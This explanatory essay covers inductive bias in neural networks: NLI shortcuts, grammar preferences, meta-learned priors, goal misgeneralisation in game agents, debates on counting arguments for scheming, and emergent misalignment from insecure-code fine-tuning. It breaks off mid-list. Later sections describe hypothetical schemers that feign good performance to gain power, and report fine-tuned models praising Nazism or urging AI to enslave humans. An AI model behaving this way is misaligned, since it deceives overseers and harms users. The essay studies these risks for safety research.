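In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both sentences contain the same words. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models use a shortcut and accept the second sentence whenever all its words appear in the first.

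The usual training data support this shortcut. MNLI, a collection with 392,702 training pairs, has 2,419 pairs in which all the second sentence's words appear in the first. The second sentence follows from the first in 2,158 of them and doesn't in the other 261, so the shortcut is right 89% of the time when it applies. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 had a negation only in the first sentence, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care", and a model could handle those with a second crude rule about negation. That leaves 128 exceptions, about one in every 3,000 training pairs. A model that used grammar would still fit the data slightly better, so accuracy doesn't favour this shortcut as it did the surgical ink.

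To find out which rule models had learned, McCoy and colleagues wrote a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs built from 30 templates. The two sentences in every pair share words, but the second follows from the first in only half of the pairs. Some pairs test narrower versions of the shortcut, such as accepting any unbroken run of words from the first sentence. For example, "The lawyer danced" is part of "The senator near the lawyer danced" but doesn't follow from it.

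They trained four models on MNLI. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, ESIM reads the words of each sentence in order, and SPINN receives a diagram of each sentence's grammar. The fourth, BERT, is an early transformer that had already been pretrained on a large amount of text. The last two columns show accuracy on the HANS pairs that test the general word-overlap shortcut.

| Model | MNLI test | Second sentence follows | Second sentence doesn't follow |
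|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 99% | 1% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 2% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 16% |

Guessing would give 50% in each of the last two columns. Scores near zero suggest that the models were systematically applying the wrong rule, since difficult sentences alone can't produce them. On a sample of the HANS pairs, online workers scored 76% and linguists 97%, and the workers did about equally well on both kinds of pair.

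BERT was wrong on every pair in which the subject and object swapped places. But in earlier tests it had been good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. It probably had the relevant feature and didn't use it for this task, like the networks that could recognise birds but classified them by background.

More varied training data helped. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates, BERT scored close to 100% in every category. It could have memorised the templates, so they repeated the experiment without some of them. With no training pairs like "Probably the artists saw the authors", BERT still learned that this sentence doesn't imply "The artists saw the authors", and its accuracy on such pairs rose from 8% to 84%. But when they left out pairs in which a passive sentence implies the second sentence, and kept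 those in which it doesn't, accuracy on the missing kind fell from 100% to 0%, apparently because BERT had replaced one crude rule with another.

### One hundred copies of BERT

A single trained model is weak evidence about a learner's preferences. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

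| Test | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI examples | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| All HANS pairs where general word overlap misleads | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra phrase, as in "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive, as in "The senators were helped by the managers" | 0% | 1% | 4% |

On average, any two runs gave the same answer on 93.1% of ordinary examples. On HANS, some runs had learned a good deal about word order and others almost nothing. The BERT model in the earlier study scored 0% on examples with swapped subjects and objects, but with another random seed the same method could have scored 66% and looked much better.

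All 100 runs failed on passive sentences, despite their different random seeds. Pretraining and the MNLI data together seem to have determined how the model generalised on some kinds of sentence but not on others.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and that small accidents determine which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that a later study by Juneja and colleagues supports this, because it found that the runs that generalised and the runs that used word overlap lay in separate basins. A basin is a region of possible weights where the training error is low, and moving between basins means passing through weights with a higher error. A run that settles in the word-overlap basin would therefore probably stay there, even with longer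 training on the same examples.

McCoy and colleagues propose reducing the variation by using either training data that cover more kinds of sentence or models with stronger inductive biases. If pretraining can supply such a bias, more pretraining should make the choice of rule more reliable.

### How much reading it takes to prefer grammar

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) took models with different amounts of pretraining and fine-tuned them to sort sentences into two classes, using training data that fitted both a grammatical rule and a surface rule. They then tested the models on sentences that the two rules put in opposite classes.

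In one task, the grammatical rule was "the main verb ends in *-ing*" and the surface rule was "the sentence contains *the*". These simplified sentences show the design:

| Use | Sentence | Grammatical rule | Surface rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The cats who eat mice are purring. | yes | yes |
| Training | Cats who are eating mice purr. | no | no |
| Test | Cats who eat mice are purring. | yes | no |
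| Test | The cats who are eating mice purr. | no | yes |

All four sentences contain one *-ing* ending, so the model has to work out which verb is the main one. Combining four grammatical features with five surface features gave 20 such tasks. The test sentences came from different templates than the training sentences, so a model couldn't succeed by recognising a template.

Warstadt and colleagues used versions of RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT. They trained three models on each of four amounts of text, from one million to one billion words, and also included the published RoBERTa model, which was trained on about 30 billion words. They first checked that each model could learn each feature when no other feature competed with it. The models almost always could, but those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words could not learn two of the grammatical features.

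When the fine-tuning data were fully ambiguous, the models trained on up to a billion words mostly followed surface rules. Only the model trained on 30 billion words chose grammatical rules with any regularity, and it still often chose surface ones. So a model may need thousands of times as much text to prefer a grammatical feature as to recognise one.

To measure the preference more finely, they replaced a small share of the training sentences with counterexamples that followed the grammatical rule but broke the surface rule.

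| Words of pretraining | Counterexamples needed before grammatical rules took over |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 1% |
| 10 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | partly taken over with none |

Description length gives a rough estimate of the size of these preferences. With 10,000 training sentences, correcting the errors of a surface rule takes about 114 extra bits if the rule is wrong 0.1% of the time, 295 if it is wrong 0.3% of the time, and 808 if it is wrong 1% of the time. If the models chose the shortest total description, the grammatical rule was between 114 and 295 bits longer than the surface rule for a model pretrained on a billion words, between 295 and 808 bits longer for one pretrained on 10 or 100 million, and about the same length for the published model. This trend fits Marty and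 colleagues' untested suggestion that pretraining shortens the description of the more robust rule.

The preference also varied a lot between pairs of rules, which a single label such as "surface bias" hides. The models rarely sorted sentences by length, even with no counterexamples, but they strongly preferred to sort by whether a sentence was in title case. The published RoBERTa usually sorted by grammar rather than by the word "the", even though the word predicted the label perfectly.

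The comparison between one billion and 30 billion words is the least certain part. There was only one published model, and it was trained on a wider mix of text, including news and web pages, so the variety of the text may have mattered as well as the amount. *Mini Minds* (2023) used some of the same tasks to test small models from BabyLM, a shared task for models trained on limited text, and reported that one of the models tended to encode surface features. Current language models are far larger than any of these, so the results are better evidence that models can learn a preference than of which preferences today's models have.

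### Training a network to learn quickly

Pretraining changes a model's preferences as a side effect of teaching it to predict text. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tried to give a network a preference they had chosen in advance.

They started from a Bayesian learner by Yang and Piantadosi that learns formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings that follow an exact rule, for example AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The learner builds rules from a few basic operations, such as joining, choosing between and repeating strings, and gives higher initial probability to rules that use fewer operations. It can often learn a language from ten or fewer examples, because it prefers "repeat AB" to a list of the strings it has seen.

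The transfer has three steps:

1. Define the prior, here a preference for languages with short rules.
2. Draw many languages at random from that prior, so that simple ones come up most often, and generate strings from each.
3. Train a network on one language after another, changing its starting weights so that it learns the next language more easily.

The third step uses model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). In each round, a copy of the network trains briefly on one language and is then tested on other strings from that language. The test errors determine how to change the original network's starting weights. McCoy and Griffiths ran 25,000 rounds with an LSTM.

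A network with a single weight shows why this helps. Suppose the best weight is 4 for one language and 6 for another, and each update halves the distance to the best weight. If the weight starts at 0, one update brings it to 2 or 3, which is 2 or 3 away from the best weight. If it starts at 5, one update brings it to 4.5 or 5.5, which is 0.5 away. MAML would move the starting weight towards 5, although 5 isn't the best weight for either language.

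They tested the network on the 56 languages that Yang and Piantadosi had used, using from one to 10,000 example strings per language. A network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian learner to reach the same score. The network with transferred starting weights needed about as many as the Bayesian learner. It took at most five minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days.

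The advantage was much smaller for English. In a preprint of the same title, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) trained networks on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between. The network with transferred weights scored 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75. With much smaller networks and one thirty-second of the text, the scores were further apart, at 51.2 and 57.4. We would expect this of an inductive bias, which matters more when there is less data.

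The transferred weights also helped with sentences that repeat a structure, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". The formal languages had contained a lot of repetition, so this improvement is easier to attribute to the transfer than the small change in perplexity is. Leaving these sentences out of one grammar test almost eliminated the difference between the networks (73.3% against 73.2%). The results for formal languages are stronger evidence than those for English. A published comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, argues that the simulations don't support the claim that the network learns English rapidly.

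### A preference for simplicity, or a counter

The transferred weights help a network learn formal languages, but the reason may not be a preference for simple rules. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) built 5,000 languages spread evenly over a range of description lengths. They trained some networks mostly on the simple languages and others mostly on the more complex ones. If the training transfers a preference for simplicity, the networks trained mostly on complex languages should have learned new languages less well, but there was no real difference between the two groups.

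Training on a single language could help as much as training on all 5,000. One that worked well consisted of the strings ABC, AABBCC, AAABBBCCC and so on, with equal numbers of each letter. The researchers kept changing which symbols stood for A, B and C so that the network couldn't memorise them. Languages whose rules need only a fixed amount of memory, such as repeating a single letter, helped little.

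Goodale and colleagues conclude that the network learns useful mechanisms, such as a counter, and then reuses them. They tested this with GRUs, which are similar to LSTMs but which earlier work had found unable to learn to count in the same way. The same training gave GRUs no benefit. This is good evidence for the explanation, although they didn't look inside the LSTMs for a counter. Their "complex" languages were also only of medium complexity, since there is no limit to how complex a language can be.

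On this account, earlier training changes which rules are readily available to the network. A network with a counter can more easily learn any rule that involves counting, whether or not that rule is the simplest one that fits. This is an inductive bias, but not necessarily the one the researchers chose. Anyone who wants to give a network a particular preference should therefore test for it directly rather than infer it from the distribution of training tasks.

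### What longer training does to a starting point

Tarshish and colleagues (2026) make a more basic objection in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*. They argue that McCoy and Griffiths moved the network's starting point but did not give it a Bayesian prior. A Bayesian learner weighs the prior against the data in every calculation. The network's earlier training affects only its starting weights, and after that it just minimises its errors on the example strings.

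Memorising often fits the examples better than the true rule does. Suppose a learner sees AB, AABB and AAABBB, from a language that adds another A and B with probability 2/3 each time. The true rule gives these strings probabilities of 1/3, 2/9 and 4/27, or about 0.011 for all three together. A learner that memorises the list can give each string a probability of 1/3, or about 0.037 together, which is about 3.4 times as much. Unlike green and grue, which fit the evidence equally well, the list fits better than the true rule. A Bayesian learner still chooses the true rule if its prior favours that rule by more than this factor, but a network that keeps reducing its errors will move towards the list.

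McCoy and Griffiths had trained for only six to 15 passes through the examples, depending on the number of examples. When Well and colleagues trained for up to about 55 passes, errors on the training strings fell but errors on new strings rose, most clearly in languages where few test strings had also appeared in training. A starting point can lose its influence as training continues. In the single-weight example, a weight that started at 0 is within 0.006 of its target after ten updates, so by then it hardly matters whether the weight started at 0 or 5.

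They also questioned the score used in the original tests, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings in a language. For the language AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on, they checked whether the network ended the string in the right place for every number of As up to 1,000.

| Training strings | Most As in a training string | Score on frequent strings | Most As with a correct ending |
|---|---|---|---|
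| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1.00 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1.00 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1.00 | 45 |

Yang and Piantadosi's learner found the exact rule, which works for strings of any length. The network reached a perfect score on frequent strings but still failed on long ones, and 10,000 times as much data didn't help. The usual score couldn't reveal this failure, because only about two in ten million strings from the language have more than 38 As.

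But the first row is also rather impressive, because after seeing ten strings with at most four As, the network could handle up to 51. The earlier training must have supplied something close to a counter, which fits Goodale and colleagues' account better than either a full Bayesian prior or mere memorisation. They tested only one of the 40 networks McCoy and Griffiths had published, though they don't expect the others to differ much.

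Part of the dispute is about the word "prior". *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) calls the starting weights that MAML finds a learned prior, because of a mathematical correspondence with Bayesian inference. Well and colleagues reply that the proof relies on assumptions, such as linear rules, that don't hold for these networks. Good starting weights combined with short training count as an inductive bias, but the two sets of experiments seem to contradict the stronger claim that the network acquired the Bayesian learner's preferences.

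### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

Large language models can also learn a task from a few examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Like fine-tuning data, these examples can fit more than one rule. Suppose a prompt contains three enthusiastic film reviews labelled A, each ending in an exclamation mark, and three hostile ones labelled B, each ending in a full stop. The model must then label an enthusiastic review that ends in a full stop. The label should be A if the rule is based on opinion, or B if it is based on punctuation. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) applies this kind of test to language models.

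Prompts isolate the effect of earlier training better than fine-tuning does. Gradient starvation can't occur while a model reads a prompt, because its weights don't change. If the model consistently generalises from the opinion in a sentence rather than the punctuation, the preference must come from its architecture, its earlier training or the wording of the prompt.

Some networks trained on many related tasks learn new ones in a similar way. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* describes recurrent networks whose weights stay fixed while their internal activity tracks the evidence. With enough training, their predictions come close to those of Bayes's rule. If a language model behaved like this, any number of ambiguous examples in the prompt would leave its preference unchanged, but counterexamples would quickly reverse it. If the model started with odds of 50 to 1 in favour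 of opinion and an assumed label error rate of 5%, one review whose label followed the punctuation instead of the opinion would reduce the odds to about 2.6 to 1. A second would bring them to about 7 to 1 in favour of punctuation.

The prompt's wording can affect the results of such tests. Gavrikov and colleagues shifted the shape bias of a vision-language model just by changing its instructions. Calling the examples "reviews" or the labels "positive" and "negative" could also suggest to a model that opinion matters. Neutral labels such as A and B reduce this problem, but a preference measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

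### Built in or learned

These experiments make it hard to treat "built in" and "learned" as opposites. BERT learned its pretrained weights from text, but those weights are already in place when fine-tuning starts, and they influence which rule it learns next. The same preference is therefore learned relative to pretraining and built in relative to fine-tuning. Something similar is true of people, if Quine was right that natural selection shaped our sense of similarity. (McCoy and Griffiths use their method only to create a bias, and make no claim that humans acquired theirs in the same way.)

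Where a preference comes from still matters, because some preferences are easier to change than others. More training on a small set of strings gradually removed the benefit of McCoy and Griffiths' starting weights, but no amount of training would give a network an ability that its architecture rules out. The architecture also limits what earlier training can supply, as with the GRUs that gained nothing from counting languages. McCoy and Griffiths' method worked less well with transformers than with LSTMs, probably for a similar reason.

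Not every preference can come from earlier data. Pretraining is itself learning from a finite set of examples, so the rules a model learns there also depend on some earlier bias. The first stage starts from a network with random weights, whose preferences come from its architecture and training procedure. The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a first stage without any bias.

A language model could even acquire a preference for green over grue from earlier data, because its training text shows which words people have used to make predictions. This preference would be based on entrenchment, so the main objection to Goodman's solution would apply to it too.

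## Game-playing agents, and which goal they learn

Some networks choose actions instead of labels. In **reinforcement learning**, a program called an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and sometimes receives a number called a reward. Training changes the agent's weights so that it collects more reward. Like labels, rewards don't fully determine what a network learns, because agents with different goals can earn the same rewards in every training level and then behave differently in a new one. "Goal" here means only the outcome an agent's behaviour appears to aim at.

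### A coin that was always on the right

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for testing whether agents can handle levels they haven't seen. The character starts at the far left and dies if it hits an obstacle. The only reward comes from collecting a coin, which lies at the far right of every level.

In these levels, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earn the same reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested which goal an agent would learn. They trained a convolutional network on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, giving it only the pixels on the screen. Then they put the coin in random places that the character could reach. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

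Success rates can hide this failure, because an agent that runs right will often touch a coin that happens to be in its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a rerun of the experiment, the trained agent collected the misplaced coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since an agent that survives longer passes more coins. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right after passing it.

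Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the training coins were spread over the rightmost 20% of the level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. A narrower rule, such as "search the last fifth of the level", would also have fitted those training levels.

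It is surprising that 2% was enough, because Shah and colleagues' networks kept using an easy feature that was wrong 5% of the time. One likely reason is that the alternative feature available to those networks was very hard to learn, while a coin is easy to see. Exceptions may also be harder to memorise in a game, where the agent would have to remember a whole route through each unusual level.

A little variation isn't always enough. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

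### Training on the worst levels

Exceptions help only if they affect training enough. Suppose one level in 1,000 has a misplaced coin worth 10 points, and an agent never collects the misplaced coins. Missing these coins lowers its average reward by only 0.01 points, so a training method that only approximately maximises average reward may never correct this behaviour.

An alternative is **regret**, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. The same agent has a regret of 10 in each unusual level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent can learn the wrong goal when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret. In tests on small grid worlds, current regret-based methods were more robust than training on random levels, though they didn't always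 find the solution the theory describes.

Like group DRO, this approach concentrates on the cases where the learner does worst. It can't help if the designers never allow the coin to move, because then running right has no regret in any level.

### Skill without the intended goal

An agent in a new environment may stop acting competently, for example by getting stuck or falling into lava. Langosco and colleagues call this a failure of capability generalisation. In **goal misgeneralisation**, the agent still acts competently but appears to maximise something other than the intended reward. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, because a skilled agent can cause bad outcomes that an incompetent one would not.

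To make the distinction exact, they compare two explanations of an agent's path. One assumes that the agent is pursuing some goal, and the other that it is a "device" with a fixed reaction to whatever is in front of it. If the agent earns little reward but its path is more probable under the first explanation than the second, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation. They checked this definition on paths through a simple grid.

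| Path through the grid | Probability that the path is goal-directed |
|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from a new starting point | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 0.9999 |

The researchers constructed these paths themselves, so the result supports the definition but is not evidence about trained networks. The calculation also requires a list of possible goals and a starting probability for each, so anyone who infers a goal from behaviour needs an inductive bias too. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

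Further tests can still rule out some goals. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level instead of moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through and kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But "move away from the starting point" also fits this behaviour. Separating that goal from "move right" would require a level where the agent starts at the right-hand end.

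The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The wall did affect the critic, whose estimate was highest just before it. The presence of a coin made no clear difference to the estimate. The actor and critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so inspecting the critic would have led to a wrong prediction of what the agent would do.

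A useful step towards the reward can also become a goal. In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up one key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests instead, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it also tried to reach the pictures of keys that showed what it was already carrying.

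### Colour, shape and earlier goals

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it followed colour rather than shape.

A much larger experiment found the opposite tendency. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Some agents had one target, and others had a second stage of training with a new target. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first. Some objects had colours or shapes the agent had never seen in training.

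Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and the colour black the weakest. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Langosco and colleagues, who tested only one pair of objects, and a thin line may be a less distinctive shape than a cross.

Brown and Young also asked whether the choices were consistent. They gave each object a score for each agent, and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B was

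1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

If object A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, an agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Scores calculated from three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training had not rewarded consistent choices between unfamiliar objects.

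Agents also still favoured features of their first target after learning to find the second. If both targets were red, the second stage strengthened the preference for red, and the agent learned much less about the new shape than it otherwise would have. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation. Reversing the order of the two stages could change the final preferences considerably, so knowing which targets an agent had trained on was not enough to predict its behaviour.

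### The counting argument for scheming

Moving the coin shows that the CoinRun agent has learned the wrong goal. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers future systems for which such a test might not work, because they would understand that people were training and testing them. He calls a system a **schemer** if it performs well in training as a strategy for gaining power later.

The CoinRun agent's goal had to lead to the coin in training, but a schemer's goal can be unrelated to the training task. Suppose a system's goal is to maximise the hydrogen in the universe. If it predicts that good scores now will protect this goal and give it more influence later, it will collect coins in training as reliably as a system whose goal is to collect them. The same reasoning would work for a great many other long-term goals.

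The strict form of the counting argument goes like this:

1. A system that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward.
2. If scheming is a good strategy, a very wide range of goals would lead a system to scheme, and so to earn high reward.
3. There are therefore more schemers than non-schemers among the possible systems that earn high reward.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

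Carlsmith puts more trust in a weaker, "hazy" version of the counting argument: there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a reason to think training avoids it. He admits that this isn't especially principled. He estimates about a 25% chance of scheming in a goal-directed system that understands its situation, is somewhat better than human level, and has gone through standard training on varied, long tasks.

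Carlsmith has several reservations. Performing well might not protect a system's goal, because training would keep adjusting its weights. The expected gain in power might also be too small or too unlikely to justify the effort. Schemers have to do extra reasoning about when to cooperate, which could lower their scores. Training will also select against any goal that lowers a system's reward before the system understands that it is being trained. He also warns that comparing how many goals there are of each kind can neglect how strongly training selects between them.

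### The argument from simplicity

Carlsmith treats simplicity as a separate argument. If training favours simple goals, and almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, then the simplest suitable goal will probably belong to a schemer. Unlike the counting argument, this one depends on a specific preference in the training process.

Carlsmith thinks the advantage of a simpler goal is tiny. He supposes that a model with a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as "honesty". Each concept then takes about a million parameters, or one millionth of the total. This overstates the saving, because a schemer would also need to understand honesty in order to imitate it. A simpler goal would save parameters only in the link between a concept and the system's motivation. Picking out one of 2⁵⁰ concepts takes 50 bits,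 so at one parameter per bit the saving would be at most about 50 parameters.

Whether 50 bits is small depends on why training would favour simplicity. If simple goals help by leaving more parameters for other uses, 50 out of a trillion is negligible. But under a prior in which probability halves with every extra bit, like the one Mingard and colleagues approximately found for small logic functions, 50 bits would change the odds by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Carlsmith's calculation is therefore convincing only against the argument that simple goals free up parameters.

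He has another objection to both. If training selected very strongly for simple goals, it should produce systems that maximise something like hydrogen even if the training tasks were all about gold coins. He doubts that it would, and the maze agents give his doubt some support, since their preferences depended heavily on what they had trained on.

### The same argument predicts overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning leads to the false conclusion that we should expect training to produce networks that overfit. A network that generalises has to give particular answers on new inputs, while one that overfits can give almost any answer, so there are many more ways to overfit.

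They illustrate this with a network trained on 992 addition problems. There are 100 million pairs of four-digit numbers (counting those with leading zeros) and 19,999 possible sums. A function that fits the training problems could give any of those sums for each of the other 99,999,008 problems. Almost none of these functions gets even half of the new problems right, but trained networks do generalise.

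Networks can overfit. Belrose and Pope cite work in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to do badly on held-out examples. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on a test set, while an ordinary network in the same experiment scored 98.5%. The overfitted networks' weights were often close to those that ordinary training finds.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

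Carlsmith replied with an analogy. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Without knowing his tastes, we should think there's a substantial chance that he chose a Chinese one. Suppose we then learn that he played golf last week, even though the city has far more cinemas than golf courses. Counting the options gave the wrong answer about his leisure, but that tells us little about his taste in food. Similarly, the fact that networks don't overfit is evidence against scheming only if whatever prevents overfitting also works against scheming.

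This reply refutes the claim that counting provides no evidence. But the counting argument is still a guess made in ignorance, and Carlsmith accepts that real evidence about what training tends to produce would quickly outweigh it.

### Which possibilities to count

Another reply is that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. In the discussion of their post, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger defended a version of the counting argument that counts programs or settings of the weights instead of functions. Suppose a network can store 1,000 bits. If a rule that generalises takes 100 bits, the other 900 can have any values, so 2⁹⁰⁰ settings contain that rule. A table of the training examples might take 600 bits, so only 2⁴⁰⁰ settings contain the table. Settings that generalise then outnumber settings that memorise by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰, and this version of the argument correctly predicts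 that networks won't overfit.

Solomonoff's prior uses the same weighting, since each extra bit halves a program's probability. Counting settings and preferring simplicity are therefore the same argument, and its conclusion depends on how many bits each kind of system needs.

Suppose the intended goal takes 30 bits to specify, and goals that would motivate scheming have half the total weight. A schemer may also need extra machinery for deciding when to cooperate, and the table shows how the odds depend on the length of that machinery. The numbers are invented.

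| Extra machinery for scheming | Odds of a schemer to a system with the intended goal |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | about 537 million to 1 |
| 20 bits | 512 to 1 |
| 29 bits | 1 to 1 |
| 40 bits | 1 to 2,048 |

One participant in the discussion argued that a very capable system would already be able to plan and deceive, so it would need little more in order to scheme. That would put us near the top of the table. But a capable system would also have a concept of the intended goal, so specifying that goal might take far fewer than 30 bits. Reasoning about when to cooperate also takes time as well as storage, and a prior based only on length ignores the time.

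Belrose rejects this framework for neural networks. In her view, the relevant kind of simplicity comes from a network's prior over functions, not from the length of a program.

The choice of what to count matters even in simple geometry. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox, which asks for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. A "random goal" is also ambiguous until someone describes the process that produces it.

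A critic of that post replied that goals compatible with human welfare would take up a tiny share of almost any space of goals. The post's author answered that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, probably very few produce one with legs. Yet evolution has produced legs many times, because it doesn't sample DNA at random. The author still thinks counting goals provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how systems are trained. This seems more defensible than saying it provides none.

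### From functions to goals

Belrose and Pope also question whether there are distinct goals to count. In the counting argument, a system seems to have a separate "goal slot", which could hold any goal while the rest of the system worked out how to achieve it. Belrose and Pope instead expect trained networks to consist of many learned habits, with "goal" as a convenient summary of the resulting behaviour. They illustrate this with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, which they think need not have a precise answer. Belrose adds that this objection is a fallback, since the counting argument already fails if the principle of indifference is false.

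Carlsmith objects that goals sometimes do explain behaviour. For example, someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there. The maze experiments are compatible with both views, because the short list of scores that predicted most of the agents' choices could equally describe the combined effect of many habits or a goal stored in a dedicated slot.

Another participant in the discussion used CoinRun as evidence, pointing out that when the coin was placed at random in 2% of training levels, the agent learned to collect coins in general, although countless strange goals would also have fit those levels. This is a good reason to doubt that training picks at random from all the goals that fit. It is much weaker evidence about scheming, because the CoinRun agent had no knowledge of its own training. An agent that only runs right loses reward when the coin is elsewhere, but a successful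 schemer would collect that coin too. More varied levels would therefore not distinguish a schemer from a system with the intended goal, just as more green emeralds before *t* do not distinguish green from grue. Any difference would have to come from the prior, the extra reasoning that scheming requires, or the stage of training before the system could scheme.

Belrose and Pope suggest one way that results about simple functions might carry over. Networks prefer functions whose output changes little when the input changes, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically when it noticed a subtle sign that it could succeed. But Peters and colleagues measured sensitivity as an average over all inputs. A function of 20 bits that returns 1 for a single input and 0 for all the others has an average sensitivity of only about 0.00004, even though changing any one bit of that input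 changes the output. A preference for low average sensitivity therefore does little to exclude behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

Mingard and colleagues' method of measuring a prior doesn't transfer to goals, because a game-playing network with random weights has no skill and pursues no particular goal. Brown and Young instead modelled how goals change during training. Their model has a few variables that determine which objects an agent will choose, and it simulates how rewards change those variables at each stage of training. It predicted agents' choices well, even for types of training sequence not used to fit the model. The agents only chose between coloured shapes, but the method doesn't require assuming that all goals are equally likely.

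## Language models trained on narrow examples, and how far the lesson spreads

When engineers fine-tune a language model on one kind of task, the examples don't determine how widely the model will apply what it learns. A training set made up entirely of faulty code fits the rule "write faulty code", but it also fits broader rules such as "give users harmful answers". As with the coin that was always on the right, the rules give different results only in situations that training left out.

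### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment or warning. The requests never mentioned security. After training, the model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests.

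The researchers then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another model to score the answers for harm. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers recommended violence, praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this **emergent misalignment**. The rate was near zero in weaker models and about 50% in GPT-4.1. OpenAI has since replaced both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so these rates don't describe its current models.

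Three control experiments changed one aspect of the training data at a time:

- Secure code in response to similar requests.
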